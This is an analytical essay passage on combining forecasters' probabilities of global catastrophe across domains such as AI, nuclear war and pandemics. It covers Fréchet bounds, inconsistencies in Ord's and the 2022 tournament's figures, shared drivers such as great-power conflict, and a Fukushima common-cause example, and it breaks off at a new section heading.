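Asking forecasters a few conditional questions can narrow the range a lot. Suppose they say B would have a 30% chance of striking if A struck. The chance of both is then 10% × 30%, or 3%. Suppose they also put the chance of both A and C at 2%, and of both B and C at 1%.

| Overlaps known | Possible total |
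|---|---|
| None | 10% to 20% |
| A and B (3%) | 13% to 17% |
| A and B (3%), A and C (2%) | 13% to 15% |
| All three pairs | 14% to 15% |

The upper limits come from building the total one domain at a time. Each new domain adds its own probability minus its overlap with everything already in the total, and that overlap is at least as large as its overlap with any single earlier domain. So the total can't exceed the sum of all the figures minus one known overlap for each domain after the first. Here that limit is 20% − 3% − 2%, or 15%.

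Subtracting every pairwise overlap from the sum gives a lower limit of 20% − 6%, or 14%. A future with exactly two catastrophes counts twice in the sum and once among the pairs, so it is correctly counted once. A future with all three counts three times in the sum and three times among the pairs, so it is not counted, and the true total can therefore be higher than 14% but not lower.

For a long table, it is best to start with the questions that pair the largest domain with each of the others, because there are only eight of them for nine rows and the largest domain usually has the most probability that could overlap. In the example, the first two questions narrowed the range from ten points to two, and the third narrowed it by only one more.

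### Expected losses add even when probabilities don't

Suppose two domains each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a billion people. The expected death toll is 100 million for each domain and 200 million for both, whether or not the catastrophes happen together. If they always happen together, there is a 10% chance of two billion deaths. If they never do, there is a 20% chance of one billion deaths, so a catastrophe is twice as likely.

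The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, so a funder who cares only about expected deaths doesn't need to know how the domains depend on each other. Carpenter and Ezell's group uses this kind of addition in its insurance model, which treats the losses from each type of AI catastrophe as a process with occasional large jumps and adds the processes together. But an insurer that wants to know how bad its worst year could be must also find out whether the jumps tend to happen at the same time.

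By the same reasoning, the plain sum of the probabilities is the expected number of domains that will produce a catastrophe, even when the domains overlap. The chances of the 18 AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* add up to more than 180%, so the expected number of kinds of catastrophic outcome within five years is more than 1.8.

Expected losses can be added across domains only if each loss is assigned to one domain. If a war and a pandemic would both have killed the same person, counting that death under both makes the expected loss too high. This matters a great deal for extinction, because each domain's figure counts the same people. Multiplying each domain's net probability of extinction (its probability if the other domains posed no risk) by eight billion and adding the results would overstate the expected deaths. Using crude probabilities (the chance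 that each domain causes extinction with the other risks present) would give the right answer.

### Ord's table

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) cover existential catastrophe over a hundred years. The table below combines his rows for natural events other than pandemics.

| Cause | Ord's figure | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.33% |
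| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.33% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| *Sum of the rows* | | 19.0% |
| *Rows combined as independent* | | 17.8% |
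| *Ord's stated total* | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

The Fréchet bounds run from 10%, the AI figure, to 19.0%, so the stated total is possible. Taken literally, that total implies an overlap of 2.3 percentage points between the rows, compared with about 1.1 points if the domains were independent. The larger overlap might suggest that Ord thinks existential catastrophes tend to occur together.

That conclusion is unreliable because the stated total is rounded. If "1 in 6" means anything from 1 in 5.5 to 1 in 6.5, the total lies between 15.4% and 18.2%. Assuming independence, the total is 17.8%, or about 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6. The plain sum is about 1 in 5.3, which rounds to 1 in 5. If the domain figures are exact, the stated total is therefore consistent with independence but not with a plain sum.

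The rows aren't exact either. Suppose Ord rounded the number after "1 in" to one significant figure, so that "1 in 30" could be anything from 1 in 25 to 1 in 35 and "1 in 10" anything from 1 in 9.5 to 1 in 15. The unrounded rows could then sum to anything from 14.4% to 21.1%, which includes the whole range for the stated total. The printed numbers are therefore consistent with rows that are exclusive, independent or strongly overlapping.

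It also isn't clear whether the rows are crude or net probabilities. Humanity can permanently lose its long-term potential only once, so the rows should add up to the total if they are crude, meaning that Ord's AI row covers only futures in which AI causes that loss first. They shouldn't if they are net, because the AI row would then also cover futures in which an engineered pandemic would have destroyed humanity's prospects before AI could.

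Ord says that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. With the other rows unchanged and independent, an AI risk of 3.3% would bring the total down to about 12%, and one of 30% would raise it to about 36%. Both changes are much larger than the difference between 16.7% and 17.8%. We can infer from the table that its parts and total don't contradict each other, and that AI makes up more than half of the total on any of these readings if its row is near 10%.

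### A total above the sum of its parts

The 2022 tournament is a better test because its organisers asked for the total as a separate question. It had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up its biological results with the Forecasting Research Institute. Hadshar swaps the two numbers, but her own table lists AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, more than the 80 she reports. The table also gives the superforecasters' median for each domain.

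| Domain | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Non-anthropogenic causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| *Sum* | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| *Stated total* | 9.05% | 1% |

If the risks are independent, the catastrophe figures combine to 7.8%, and the Fréchet bounds run from 4% to 7.98%. The stated total for catastrophe is about one percentage point above the upper bound, and the stated total for extinction is more than twice its upper bound. Dependence can't explain either gap, because overlap between domains can only make the total smaller than the sum.

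The obvious explanation for the shortfall is that the list omits some causes, including climate change, nanotechnology and anything unforeseen. If those causes were independent of the rest, they would need a combined 1.4% chance of producing a catastrophe to bring the total up to 9.05%. That is about 15% of the total, a modest share compared with Ord's estimate, in which the two rows for other and unforeseen risks make up nearly a third of the total.

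For extinction, the same explanation requires a residual of about 0.53%, which is larger than the figure for AI. The figures for 2030 and 2050 make this explanation look even less likely. Hadshar gives figures for those dates in every domain except biological risk, which has figures only for 2100.

| | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: AI, nuclear and non-anthropogenic | 0.51% | 2.58% | 6.18% |
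| Catastrophe: stated total | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| Extinction: AI, nuclear and non-anthropogenic | 0.0015% | 0.041% | 0.46% |
| Extinction: stated total | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

The three domains account for only 14% of the stated extinction risk by 2050, which leaves a risk of about 0.26% for pathogens and everything else. Pathogens can account for little of this, because their estimated risk for the whole period to 2100 is 0.012%, and the risk by 2050 can't be larger. Causes not listed in the table would together have to be about eight times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2050. It is hard to believe that the superforecasters thought so, given how many of their arguments about extinction concerned AI.

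The biological survey could explain part of the catastrophe gap. The organisers worried that written arguments about deadly pathogens might help someone make one, so they kept the biological questions out of the main tournament. Williams explains that participants answered them in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons, and that 73 of the 89 superforecasters completed the later survey. The biological figures come from that later survey.

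The people who answered that survey seem to have been less worried than the rest. Hadshar reports that their median for extinction from AI was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for all the superforecasters. People who gave low figures for AI also tended to give low figures for biology, so the biological median is probably too low for the full group. The biological median for catastrophe would have to rise from 1.8% to about 2.9% to close the catastrophe gap, which is proportionally similar to the difference between the two AI medians. The biological median for extinction would have to be 45 times higher to close the extinction gap.

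Taking medians can create a gap between the sum of the domain figures and the total, even when every forecaster is consistent. For example, three forecasters might each fear a different domain and think that no two catastrophes could both happen.

| | AI | Nuclear | Biological | Own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5% | 1% | 1% | 7% |
| Second person | 1% | 5% | 1% | 7% |
| Third person | 1% | 1% | 5% | 7% |
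| *Median* | 1% | 1% | 1% | 7% |
| *Mean* | 2.33% | 2.33% | 2.33% | 7% |

The domain medians add up to 3%, less than half of the median total, even though nobody has made a mistake. The means do add up to the mean total. The medians would too if participants ranked in the same order in every domain, from the highest figure to the lowest. The tournament's participants partly followed this pattern, since their answers were highly correlated across topics, but the match was far from perfect.

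The medians and means here are calculated from the individual answers of both groups together, converted to annual risks, with answers of exactly zero left out. The median risks of extinction from AI, nuclear weapons and non-anthropogenic causes add up to 0.014% a year, about half the median of 0.029% for extinction from any cause. The means for the same three causes add up to 0.149%, which is 90% of the mean total of 0.165%. The remaining 10% has to cover pathogens and all causes not listed separately, which seems reasonable.

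Most of the extinction gap therefore seems to come from using medians. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a few very worried people have a large effect on the means. The highest total was about 4% a year, nearly 25 times the average. Those people's figures may be consistent even if other people's are not. The means also combine the superforecasters with others, so we can't use them to check whether the superforecasters' own figures are consistent.

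Incoherence between the domain figures and the total is hard to rule out. The bias that support theory describes would have the opposite effect, making the parts too large compared with the whole. But people can also struggle with very small numbers. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute's research director concedes that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events. The superforecasters' extinction totals of 0.01%, 0.3% and 1% are suspiciously round. Someone who thinks "very unlikely" and writes 1% for extinction from any cause might write 0.1% for each of four domains without checking their sum against the total.

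Sampling error also affects the comparison. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement observed that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median extinction total was twice the lower end. If the interval for catastrophe is even a quarter as wide, a gap of one point in nine means little. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.47% and 1%.

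The experts' figures also come from different groups, so there may be nobody in the tournament who held all of these beliefs. For extinction by 2100, Hadshar gives 3% as the AI experts' median for AI, and Williams gives 1.01% as the biological experts' figure for pathogens, from only seven people. A reader of the announcement cites 0.55% for nuclear weapons from the nuclear experts. These add up to about 4.6%, compared with a total of 6%, but the total comes from all the experts, including many who specialise in none of the three domains.

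The tournament's stated totals are its best estimates of total risk, and the domain medians are useful for comparing domains. Subtracting the domain medians from the total doesn't give a sound estimate of the risk from everything else. For extinction, it would make "everything else" the most dangerous domain, mainly because of the way the organisers summarised the answers.

### An out-of-date Metaculus total

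Some gaps between the domain figures and the stated total are clerical errors. The seven catastrophe figures in the September 2023 summary of Metaculus's Ragnarök series add up to 12.7%, or 12.2% if combined as independent risks, but the total given for independent risks in the accompanying text is about 17%.

The summary also keeps the June 2022 table, which gives 9.3%, so the 17% matches neither table. The text's figure for near extinction, about 1.9%, matches the 2022 table, while the 2023 table gives almost 3.7%. The text also says that nuclear war and engineered pathogens are the most likely causes of a major catastrophe, though AI comes first in both tables. The 17% is probably left over from forecasts made before June 2022. Quoting it as the 2023 total would overstate the combined risk by more than a third.

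Metaculus also has a question about a catastrophe from any cause. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Metaculus estimate for this question rose from 30% in summer 2022 to 38% a year later, while the estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15%. If AI risk were independent of the other risks and those had stayed the same, its increase would have raised the total from 30% to about 37%, close to the reported 38%.

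But 38% is three times the sum of the figures in the September 2023 table, probably mainly because the table gives more weight to forecasters with good track records, while the direct question's published estimate weights users more equally. The table's AI figure is 6.16%, less than half of the 15% that Astral Codex Ten reports. Each set of numbers may be reasonable, but taking the parts from one and the total from the other makes it look as if most of the risk comes from unknown causes.

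Astral Codex Ten also tries to update the tournament by applying Metaculus's proportional increases to the superforecasters' answers, which gives about 11% for the total and 5% for AI. Scaling the two separately makes them slightly inconsistent. Raising AI from 2.13% to 5.3% and leaving the other risks unchanged would take the total to 12.0%, whereas scaling the total directly gives 11.5%. Changing the domain figure and recalculating the total is safer.

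### Figures from 2025 and 2026

All of these forecasts are old, and the tournament forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT. No newer source in the same form gives both a total and a figure for every domain. The 2025 Metaculus shares cover all the main causes, but they must be multiplied by a separate total to give probabilities.

The closest recent match is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, which asked only about AI and about any cause. Under rapid progress, the experts' median estimates were 10% for AI and 15% for any cause. If one person held both beliefs, their chance of a catastrophe from something other than AI would be between 5% and 15%, and it would be 5.6% if AI and non-AI catastrophes were independent.

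In the slow-progress scenario, the median expert puts the AI risk at 2%, and the median share of the total due to AI is about 30%. Together these suggest a total risk of nearly 7% and a non-AI risk of about 5%, so the experts seem to expect a similar non-AI risk in both scenarios. The 2022 superforecasters' figures for the other domains combine to a similar figure, nearly 6%, although they were different people from the experts and the survey doesn't divide the non-AI risk into nuclear, biological and other causes.

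*Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* gives a 2025 figure for biology: the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI systems reached certain benchmarks, such as matching teams of experts at solving problems in virology. Experts and superforecasters didn't expect AI to reach these benchmarks before 2030, but further research indicated that it had already reached some of them. The experts' estimates fell almost back to the original level if safeguards were added, such as mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

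These figures don't belong in the biological row of a catastrophe table, because their threshold is 8,000 times lower than the tournament's 800 million deaths. At 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in 75 years is 20%, and at 1.5% it is 68%. The fivefold increase could be a reason to raise an existing biological figure, but an AI system that makes smaller epidemics five times as likely may not do the same for the very worst ones.

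### What to check when the parts and the total disagree

The order matters, because the cheap checks explain many gaps and the expensive ones are pointless if the numbers don't belong together.

1. **Compare the definitions.** The parts and the total need the same outcome, period and conditions. A 2100 figure for AI under rapid progress doesn't belong beside an unconditional total.
2. **Compare the sources.** The same people should have answered on the same dates, and whoever summarised their answers should have used one method throughout. Samotsvety's geometric means, for example, don't add up any more reliably than medians do.
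3. **Redo the arithmetic.** This takes a minute and would have caught the 17%.
4. **Read the attribution rule.** It shows whether one catastrophe can appear in two rows. The question's wording should also show whether the figures are crude or net.
5. **Calculate the Fréchet bounds, allowing for rounding.** A total below the largest row is a contradiction that no assumption about dependence can repair. A total between the largest row and the sum could result from overlap. If the total is above the sum, the likeliest reasons are a missing residual domain or a problem with the way someone combined the answers.
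6. **Check each person separately.** Add up each forecaster's own figures, compare them with that person's total, and count how many people fall outside their own bounds. If the individual answers aren't available, compare means as well as medians.
7. **Ask the forecasters about what is left.** If the total is too high, ask directly for a residual figure. If it is lower than independence implies, ask how likely the largest domain's catastrophe is to coincide with each of the others, and why.

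## Finding the causes that several domains share

When forecasters say that two catastrophes are likely to coincide, we need to know how that would happen to tell whether preventing one would help with the other.

### Four kinds of dependence

One catastrophe can trigger another. A nuclear war could destroy the hospitals, vaccine factories and supply routes needed to contain a new disease, so that an outbreak that might have killed one person in a thousand kills one in ten. The effect is often much stronger in one direction. It is harder to see, for example, how a pandemic would start a nuclear war.

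Two catastrophes can also have a shared driver, a condition that makes both more likely without either causing the other. *Risks from great power conflicts* (Tse, 2018) compares conflict between great powers to smoking, which kills people through lung cancer and several other diseases. Persuading someone never to start smoking lowers their risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, while curing a smoker's lung cancer doesn't lower their risk of heart disease.

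Domains can also share a safeguard, which limits the harm after a catastrophe begins. Large food reserves would reduce the number of people who starve after a war or a volcanic eruption, though they don't affect how often either begins. If governments let the reserves run down, a nuclear war and a supervolcanic eruption both become more likely to kill a tenth of humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a newer version of this problem, in which essential institutions rely on the same AI models or infrastructure. Their failures may then become correlated, so a hospital system and a power company could lose their defences on the same day.

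Finally, one outcome can make another less likely. A nuclear war that destroyed the world's chip factories would probably delay advanced AI, and with it any AI catastrophe. Extinction from one domain is the extreme case, because it rules out later deaths from all the others.

An odder example involves the "great filter", a name for whatever stops lifeless matter from eventually producing civilisations that spread visibly through space. We see no such civilisations, so a filter seems to exist, and it may still lie ahead of us. The usual argument is that a hostile superintelligence is unlikely to be the filter, because it would probably spread visibly through space itself. *When two existential risks are better than one* (Miller, 2018) treats the filter and unfriendly AI as dangers that can't both threaten us. It concludes that convincing evidence for both should possibly make us more optimistic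 than convincing evidence for only one.

An alarm for a second danger can make us less confident that the first is real. For example, a detector might usually work perfectly but, when broken, sound an alarm for every danger on its list. If it sounds the alarm for only one of two dangers that can't both be real, it must be working, so that danger is real. If it sounds both alarms, it must be broken, and we return to what we believed before the alarms. This dependence is between our beliefs about the two dangers, so nobody could use it to reduce one danger by increasing the other.

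Several mechanisms can connect the same pair of domains. A nuclear war might make natural pandemics deadlier and also set back the laboratories that could engineer one. If the two effects canceled out, the probability of a biological catastrophe would be the same with or without the war, and the domains would pass any statistical test for independence. But a policy that affected only one mechanism could change the biological risk a great deal.

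### Listing the conditions

To find shared causes, analysts can start by listing, for each domain, what would have to be true for it to produce a catastrophe, including which safeguards would have to fail. For an engineered pandemic, the list might include a group with the motive and skill to make a pathogen, access to the materials, slow detection, and too few vaccines. For nuclear war, it might include a crisis between nuclear-armed states, a decision or error that leads to a launch, and a failure to stop the escalation. It helps to have a different person write each list, because someone who writes them all may carry a favourite explanation from one to the next.

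The next step is to find conditions that appear on more than one list, perhaps in different words, and record the direction of each effect. In the invented table below, a plus means the condition makes a catastrophe in that domain more likely, and a minus means it makes one less likely.

| Condition | AI | Biological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| War or acute rivalry between great powers | + | + | + |
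| More capable AI | + | + and − | + and − |
| Quick international cooperation in a crisis | − | − | − |
| Large food reserves | 0 | − | − |
| Long economic stagnation | ? | ? | ? |

Each sign needs a written reason so that other people can dispute it. Stagnation has question marks because it could make governments poorer and more hostile but could also slow the development of dangerous technology. It is usually better to split a condition that has both signs. "More capable AI" could become "AI helps people design pathogens" and "AI helps people develop vaccines", which forecasters can estimate separately.

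Some shared conditions are too broad to be useful. Bad government, for example, probably raises every risk on the list, but nobody can say what the world would look like without it. A condition is worth keeping if it could plausibly be present or absent during the period and forecasters can estimate how the probabilities would differ between the two cases.

### The flood at Fukushima

The last step is to draw the domains and their conditions in a diagram, with each shared condition shown only once. Engineers often use a fault tree, which starts with the failure at the top and works down to its causes. At an "or" junction, any one of the causes below is enough to produce the failure, and at an "and" junction all of them must occur. A causal diagram is looser and has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. It is easier to use when a condition raises one risk and lowers another.

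Drawing a condition once has a large effect on the numbers. Suppose a power plant has two backup generators in its basement, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both generators fail one time in 10,000. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that disables both raises the chance of losing both to about 1 in 900. With a third generator in the same basement, the chance of losing all three would still be about 1 in 1,000, while an engineer who forgot the flood would expect one in a million.

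Something similar happened at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* examines how the plant's safeguards failed. Seven power lines supplied the site from outside, but six ran to the same substation, and some stretches of pylons carried four lines each. The earthquake cut off all outside power. The 12 available emergency generators started automatically, as designed (a thirteenth was out of service for inspection).

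Then the tsunami arrived, and only one generator kept working. Most of the others were in basements that flooded. Two were on a ground floor and stayed dry. They were cooled by air, while the older ones used seawater, so they appeared to be a different kind of safeguard. But the water disabled their switchboards, which were in the basement.

The flood also knocked out the batteries at Units 1, 2 and 4 and the motors of the seawater pumps used for cooling. It damaged so much of the switchgear at Units 1 to 5 that even a working generator couldn't have delivered power to the emergency circuits. Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA, likewise concluded that flooding had disabled one of Unit 1's emergency power systems. Operators lost most of their instruments along with their means of cooling the reactors, and the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

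Four months before the accident, a safety review put the chance of core damage at Unit 1 at 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or about once in 26 million years. The calculation left out floods, fires, earthquakes and tsunamis. In 1991 a corroded pipe had leaked seawater into a generator room at the same unit. Given this warning, the IAEA argues, the chance of a flood reaching the generators, batteries and switchgear was at least 1 in 1,000 per reactor each year. Such a flood would probably have led to core damage. The IAEA's figure is more than 25,000 times the review's. It is a rough estimate made with hindsight, but even if it were a hundred times too high, the review would still have left out nearly all of the risk.

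The plant's designers had formally met the international requirement for backup power, which was to assume that any single component might fail, but they hadn't systematically checked what could make several components fail together. Someone listing safeguards against a global catastrophe can make the same mistake by counting hospitals, vaccine production and food aid separately when all three need electricity and working trade routes.

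### Ord's measure of a risk factor

Ord calls a condition that increases existential risk a risk factor, whether or not it could destroy humanity's potential by itself. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* gives the name "security factor" to a condition that decreases the risk. Ord's measure of a risk factor's importance is a difference between two totals:

Contribution of a factor = total risk with the factor as it is − total risk with the factor at its lowest

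In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Ord imagines pressing a button that guarantees no great-power war for a century. He thinks this would remove about a tenth of the total existential risk. A tenth of his one-in-six estimate is one in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points.

Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at only 0.1%, so preventing nuclear war can account for very little of this reduction. Most of it would have to come from lower risk from AI, engineered pandemics and the two rows for other and unforeseen human-made risks, because nothing else in his table is large enough. An estimate of the value of peace based only on the nuclear row would be too low by a factor of about seventeen.

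The contributions of different factors needn't add up to the total risk. If a particular catastrophe would require both a great-power war and a failure of leadership, preventing either one would prevent the catastrophe. Its probability therefore counts in full toward each factor's contribution, and adding the contributions counts it twice. Ord makes the same point in the interview when he says that once someone has pressed one button, the next one does less than it would have done alone.

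Ord's treatment of climate change shows why it matters which risks a factor affects. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming, and that extreme warming would make an existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic ten times as likely. Ord puts the natural pandemic risk at only 1 in 10,000, so the connection adds less than 0.005 percentage points to the total. But if the ordinary strain of dealing with climate change made AI and engineered pandemics a tenth more dangerous, it would account for about 1.2 percentage points. That is slightly above Ord's own guess of 0.1% to 1% for climate change as a risk factor. He calls these numbers very rough and says he'd welcome attempts to construct more worrying cases.

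He also worries that people could misuse the idea to justify work they already wanted to do, since they can argue that almost any good cause reduces existential risk somehow. Asking how much it would reduce the risk is a partial defence, because "better education reduces existential risk" is easy to say but hard to quantify.

*A Critique of The Precipice* praises Ord's mathematics for combining risks but objects that he gives several ways to judge a risk's importance and no rule for combining them. One person might put AI first because its probability is highest, and another might choose nuclear war because it could come sooner and would leave humanity more vulnerable to other dangers. Ord's measure can settle part of this disagreement. If nuclear war makes other catastrophes more likely, the difference between the two totals already includes that effect, in the same units as the direct risk.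 The measure doesn't determine how much extra weight to give a danger because it could come soon.

### Great-power conflict as a driver

The Second World War killed about 75 million people, roughly 3% of the world's population. That is well below the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, but the war also produced the first nuclear weapons. A future war might likewise do most of its damage by increasing other risks.

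*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) puts the chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%, and the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%. The post describes three routes from rivalry to existential catastrophe. Tension could make other dangers worse without any fighting, a war could destroy civilisation directly, or a war could leave survivors too weak to withstand a later disaster.

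The estimated chance that such a war causes an existential disaster by 2100 is 1–2%. If serious conflict has a 35% chance, roughly 3–6% of such conflicts would end in an existential disaster. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a range of 0.05% to 2% for the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century, so the uncertainty is large even for the most direct route.

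Neither figure is comparable with Ord's 1.7 points, because his button would also remove the risk that comes from preparing for war and failing to cooperate. That risk is not in poppinfresh's model because its size and even its direction were too uncertain, but it could easily be the most important route. Effective Thesis' *Preventing Great Power Conflict* describes how countries might race to build more powerful AI systems and pay less attention to safety, and how rivalry could weaken cooperation against pandemics even without a war.

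Tension may also reduce some risks by encouraging governments to develop better defences, which could protect people from accidents as well as attacks. Countries in a divided world may also be less likely to all make the same mistake, and poppinfresh notes that Covid-19 could have been worse if all governments had adopted policies like those of the United States. A forum post also called *Great power conflict* adds that a war would change when and in what circumstances superintelligence arrives, with consequences that are hard to judge.

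A plus sign in all three columns seems reasonable for war itself. It is less certain for rivalry without war, especially in the biological column, where the same research budget could pay for weapons or vaccines. The AI column is probably the most important to get right because Ord and many other forecasters put most of the risk there. A race would leave developers less time for testing, and it is hard to think of an equally direct way for rivalry to make AI safer.

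### AI capability as a driver

AI needs two places in a causal diagram. One is for an AI catastrophe, which is an event with its own row in the table. The other is for the capability of AI systems, a condition that can also affect the biological and nuclear rows, even if no AI system escapes human control.

In the 2025 forecasts described earlier, experts expected safeguards such as the screening of orders for genetic material to cancel nearly all of the extra epidemic risk from AI. Screening works at the laboratory stage, so it would reduce the danger without making the AI systems less capable. An estimate of AI's effect on biological risk is therefore hard to interpret if the forecaster doesn't say which safeguards are in place.

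AI could also reduce biological risk by helping people detect outbreaks sooner or design vaccines faster, as one of the tournament's teams argued. But the added risk may come before the protection, because a small group of attackers needs to succeed only once, while a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacture before it protects many people. If AI speeds up the design of both pathogens and vaccines but not vaccine manufacture, attackers gain more.

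Tables of global catastrophes rarely list cyber attacks separately, but cyber attacks could contribute to several of the catastrophes listed. An attacker might steal an advanced AI model, break into a laboratory's records or interfere with a nuclear warning system. AI that is good at finding software flaws would make all three easier. It would also help the software's owners find and repair the same flaws. Whether it helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on whether the owners install the repairs before someone attacks. Repairs are easier to install on a web browser that updates itself than on old control equipment that its operator can't switch off. The shared models that Sienicki and Sienicki worry about could increase the risk, because a single undiscovered flaw might let an attacker into many institutions at once.

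In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the experts seemed to expect about the same non-AI risk whether AI progress is rapid or slow. Taken at face value, this suggests that AI progress hardly affects risk in the other domains.

It would be a mistake to read the survey that way. The AI figure may already include much of AI's effect on biology, because an engineered pandemic that depended on AI could count as AI-related. Forecasting what happens if progress is rapid is also different from forecasting what would happen if someone made it rapid. Rapid progress may be more likely in a world where great powers are already racing each other. Some of the extra risk in the rapid scenario would then be due to the rivalry, and slowing AI down would reduce the risk by less than the comparison suggests.

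### A three-domain example

A small model with three domains and one shared driver, such as a great-power war, shows how the driver affects the total risk. The probabilities are invented, and the model assumes that the driver causes the changes in risk.

The driver has a 20% chance of being present during the period. Once we know whether it is present, the three domains are independent.

| | Driver present (20%) | Driver absent (80%) | Overall |
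|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 20% | 5% | 8% |
| Biological catastrophe | 10% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| *At least one* | 35.2% | 5.95% | 11.8% |

Each overall figure is a weighted average. For AI, it is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5%, or 8%. To find the total, we first multiply the chances of escape within each column. With the driver present, the chance of escaping all three catastrophes is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 64.8%, which leaves a 35.2% chance of at least one. With the driver absent, it is 0.95 × 0.99 × 1, or 94.05%, which leaves 5.95%. The total is then

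0.2 × 35.2% + 0.8 × 5.95% = 11.8%

Someone who had only the three overall figures and assumed the domains were independent would calculate 1 − 0.92 × 0.972 × 0.98, or 12.4%. That is off by 0.6 points, far less than forecasters usually disagree about any one domain.

The dependence is nonetheless strong. If a biological catastrophe happened, the chance of a nuclear one would rise from 2% to 7.1%, because the first would be evidence that the driver was present. The chance of more than one catastrophe is 0.96%, compared with 0.43% if the domains were independent. These cases have little effect on the total because they are rare either way.

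If a government could guarantee that the driver would be absent, the total risk would fall from 11.8% to 5.95%. By Ord's measure, the driver therefore contributes 5.85 points, about half of the total. The AI risk would fall by 3 points, the biological risk by 1.8 and the nuclear risk by 2. These add up to 6.8 points rather than 5.85 because some futures contain more than one of the catastrophes. A nuclear specialist who valued peace only for preventing nuclear catastrophes would miss most of its benefit.

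Halving the chance of the driver, from 20% to 10%, would reduce the total by 2.9 points. Eliminating biological catastrophes entirely would reduce it by at most 2.8 points, and eliminating nuclear ones by at most 2.

If the three domains had the same overall probabilities but were independent, with no shared driver, the table of domain probabilities would be identical and the total nearly the same. But preventing a great-power war would then not reduce the risk. An analyst who ignores dependence can therefore get the total almost right and still give a government very bad advice. The shared driver also makes it harder to divide the 11.8% among the three domains.

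### Whether hazards are the right thing to count

Some researchers think a list of domains is a poor starting point, even with the links between domains carefully mapped. Deogin (2022), in *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, argues that researchers pay too much attention to hazards and too little to vulnerability, exposure and response. He compares this to a peanut allergy, where removing peanuts from the world is only one way to keep the allergic person alive.

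In one of Deogin's examples, a deadly pandemic can spread only because of global trade. Governments respond by cutting transport, which combines with climate change to cause famines. Civilisation collapses, though neither the disease nor the famines would have been enough alone. It isn't obvious which domain the collapse should be attributed to. Deogin also argues that the world's food, finance and climate systems are so closely connected that nobody can predict where a cascade will start or when it will become unstoppable. He therefore prefers exploring a range of possible futures to forecasting which will occur. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, similarly criticise "simplistic, threat-based models of risk assessment", which they consider out of step with best practice in climate science and disaster planning.

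Ord's remarks about "double catastrophes" offer one reply. If two independent events each have a 1 in 100 chance, both will happen only one time in 10,000, so stories in which several things go wrong tend to be less likely than they feel. He accepts that a strong correlation would change this. The correlation in the three-domain example is fairly strong, yet only about one in twelve of its catastrophic futures contains more than one catastrophe.

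This reply works well against the idea that most of the danger comes from several catastrophes coinciding. It is weaker against Deogin's pandemic, where the combined events needn't be catastrophes themselves. Smaller shocks are much more common, so the chance of two happening together may not be negligible. The reply also doesn't affect the argument about shared causes. In the example, the driver accounts for half of the risk even though double catastrophes are rare.

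A better reply is that a causal diagram can include everything Deogin wants to add, such as food reserves, trade routes and government responses, with arrows from each to every domain it affects. Calculating the total risk doesn't require assuming that hazards act separately. The objection is a good reason to distrust a table of domains that leaves out these links, but the risk can still be estimated.

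The diagram has trouble with feedback. If a food shortage leads to war and the war worsens the shortage, the arrows form a loop, and the usual calculations no longer work. An analyst can avoid this by drawing a separate shortage and war for each year, but then has to estimate many more probabilities, most of them with no data. People may learn more about such cascades from exploring scenarios than from a detailed calculation with invented inputs.

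*A Critique of The Precipice* suggests a practical compromise of first making the systems people need to survive, such as food, water and medicine, resilient to an acceptable level, and then working on particular risks. This makes sense for dangers nobody has foreseen, because stored food is useful whatever ruined the harvest. But someone still has to decide what level is acceptable. Deogin admits that an approach based on staying within safe limits makes it hard to choose between priorities. A government with money for either grain stores or arms-control talks needs at least a rough idea of how much each would reduce the total risk.

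## Testing dependence against the historical record

A causal diagram shows how two domains could depend on each other, and we can check whether they do against the historical record. If wars and epidemics have tended to occur in the same years, they are probably dependent, whatever the reason. The test is simple, but for rare events it needs far more data than the historical record contains.

### Counting joint years

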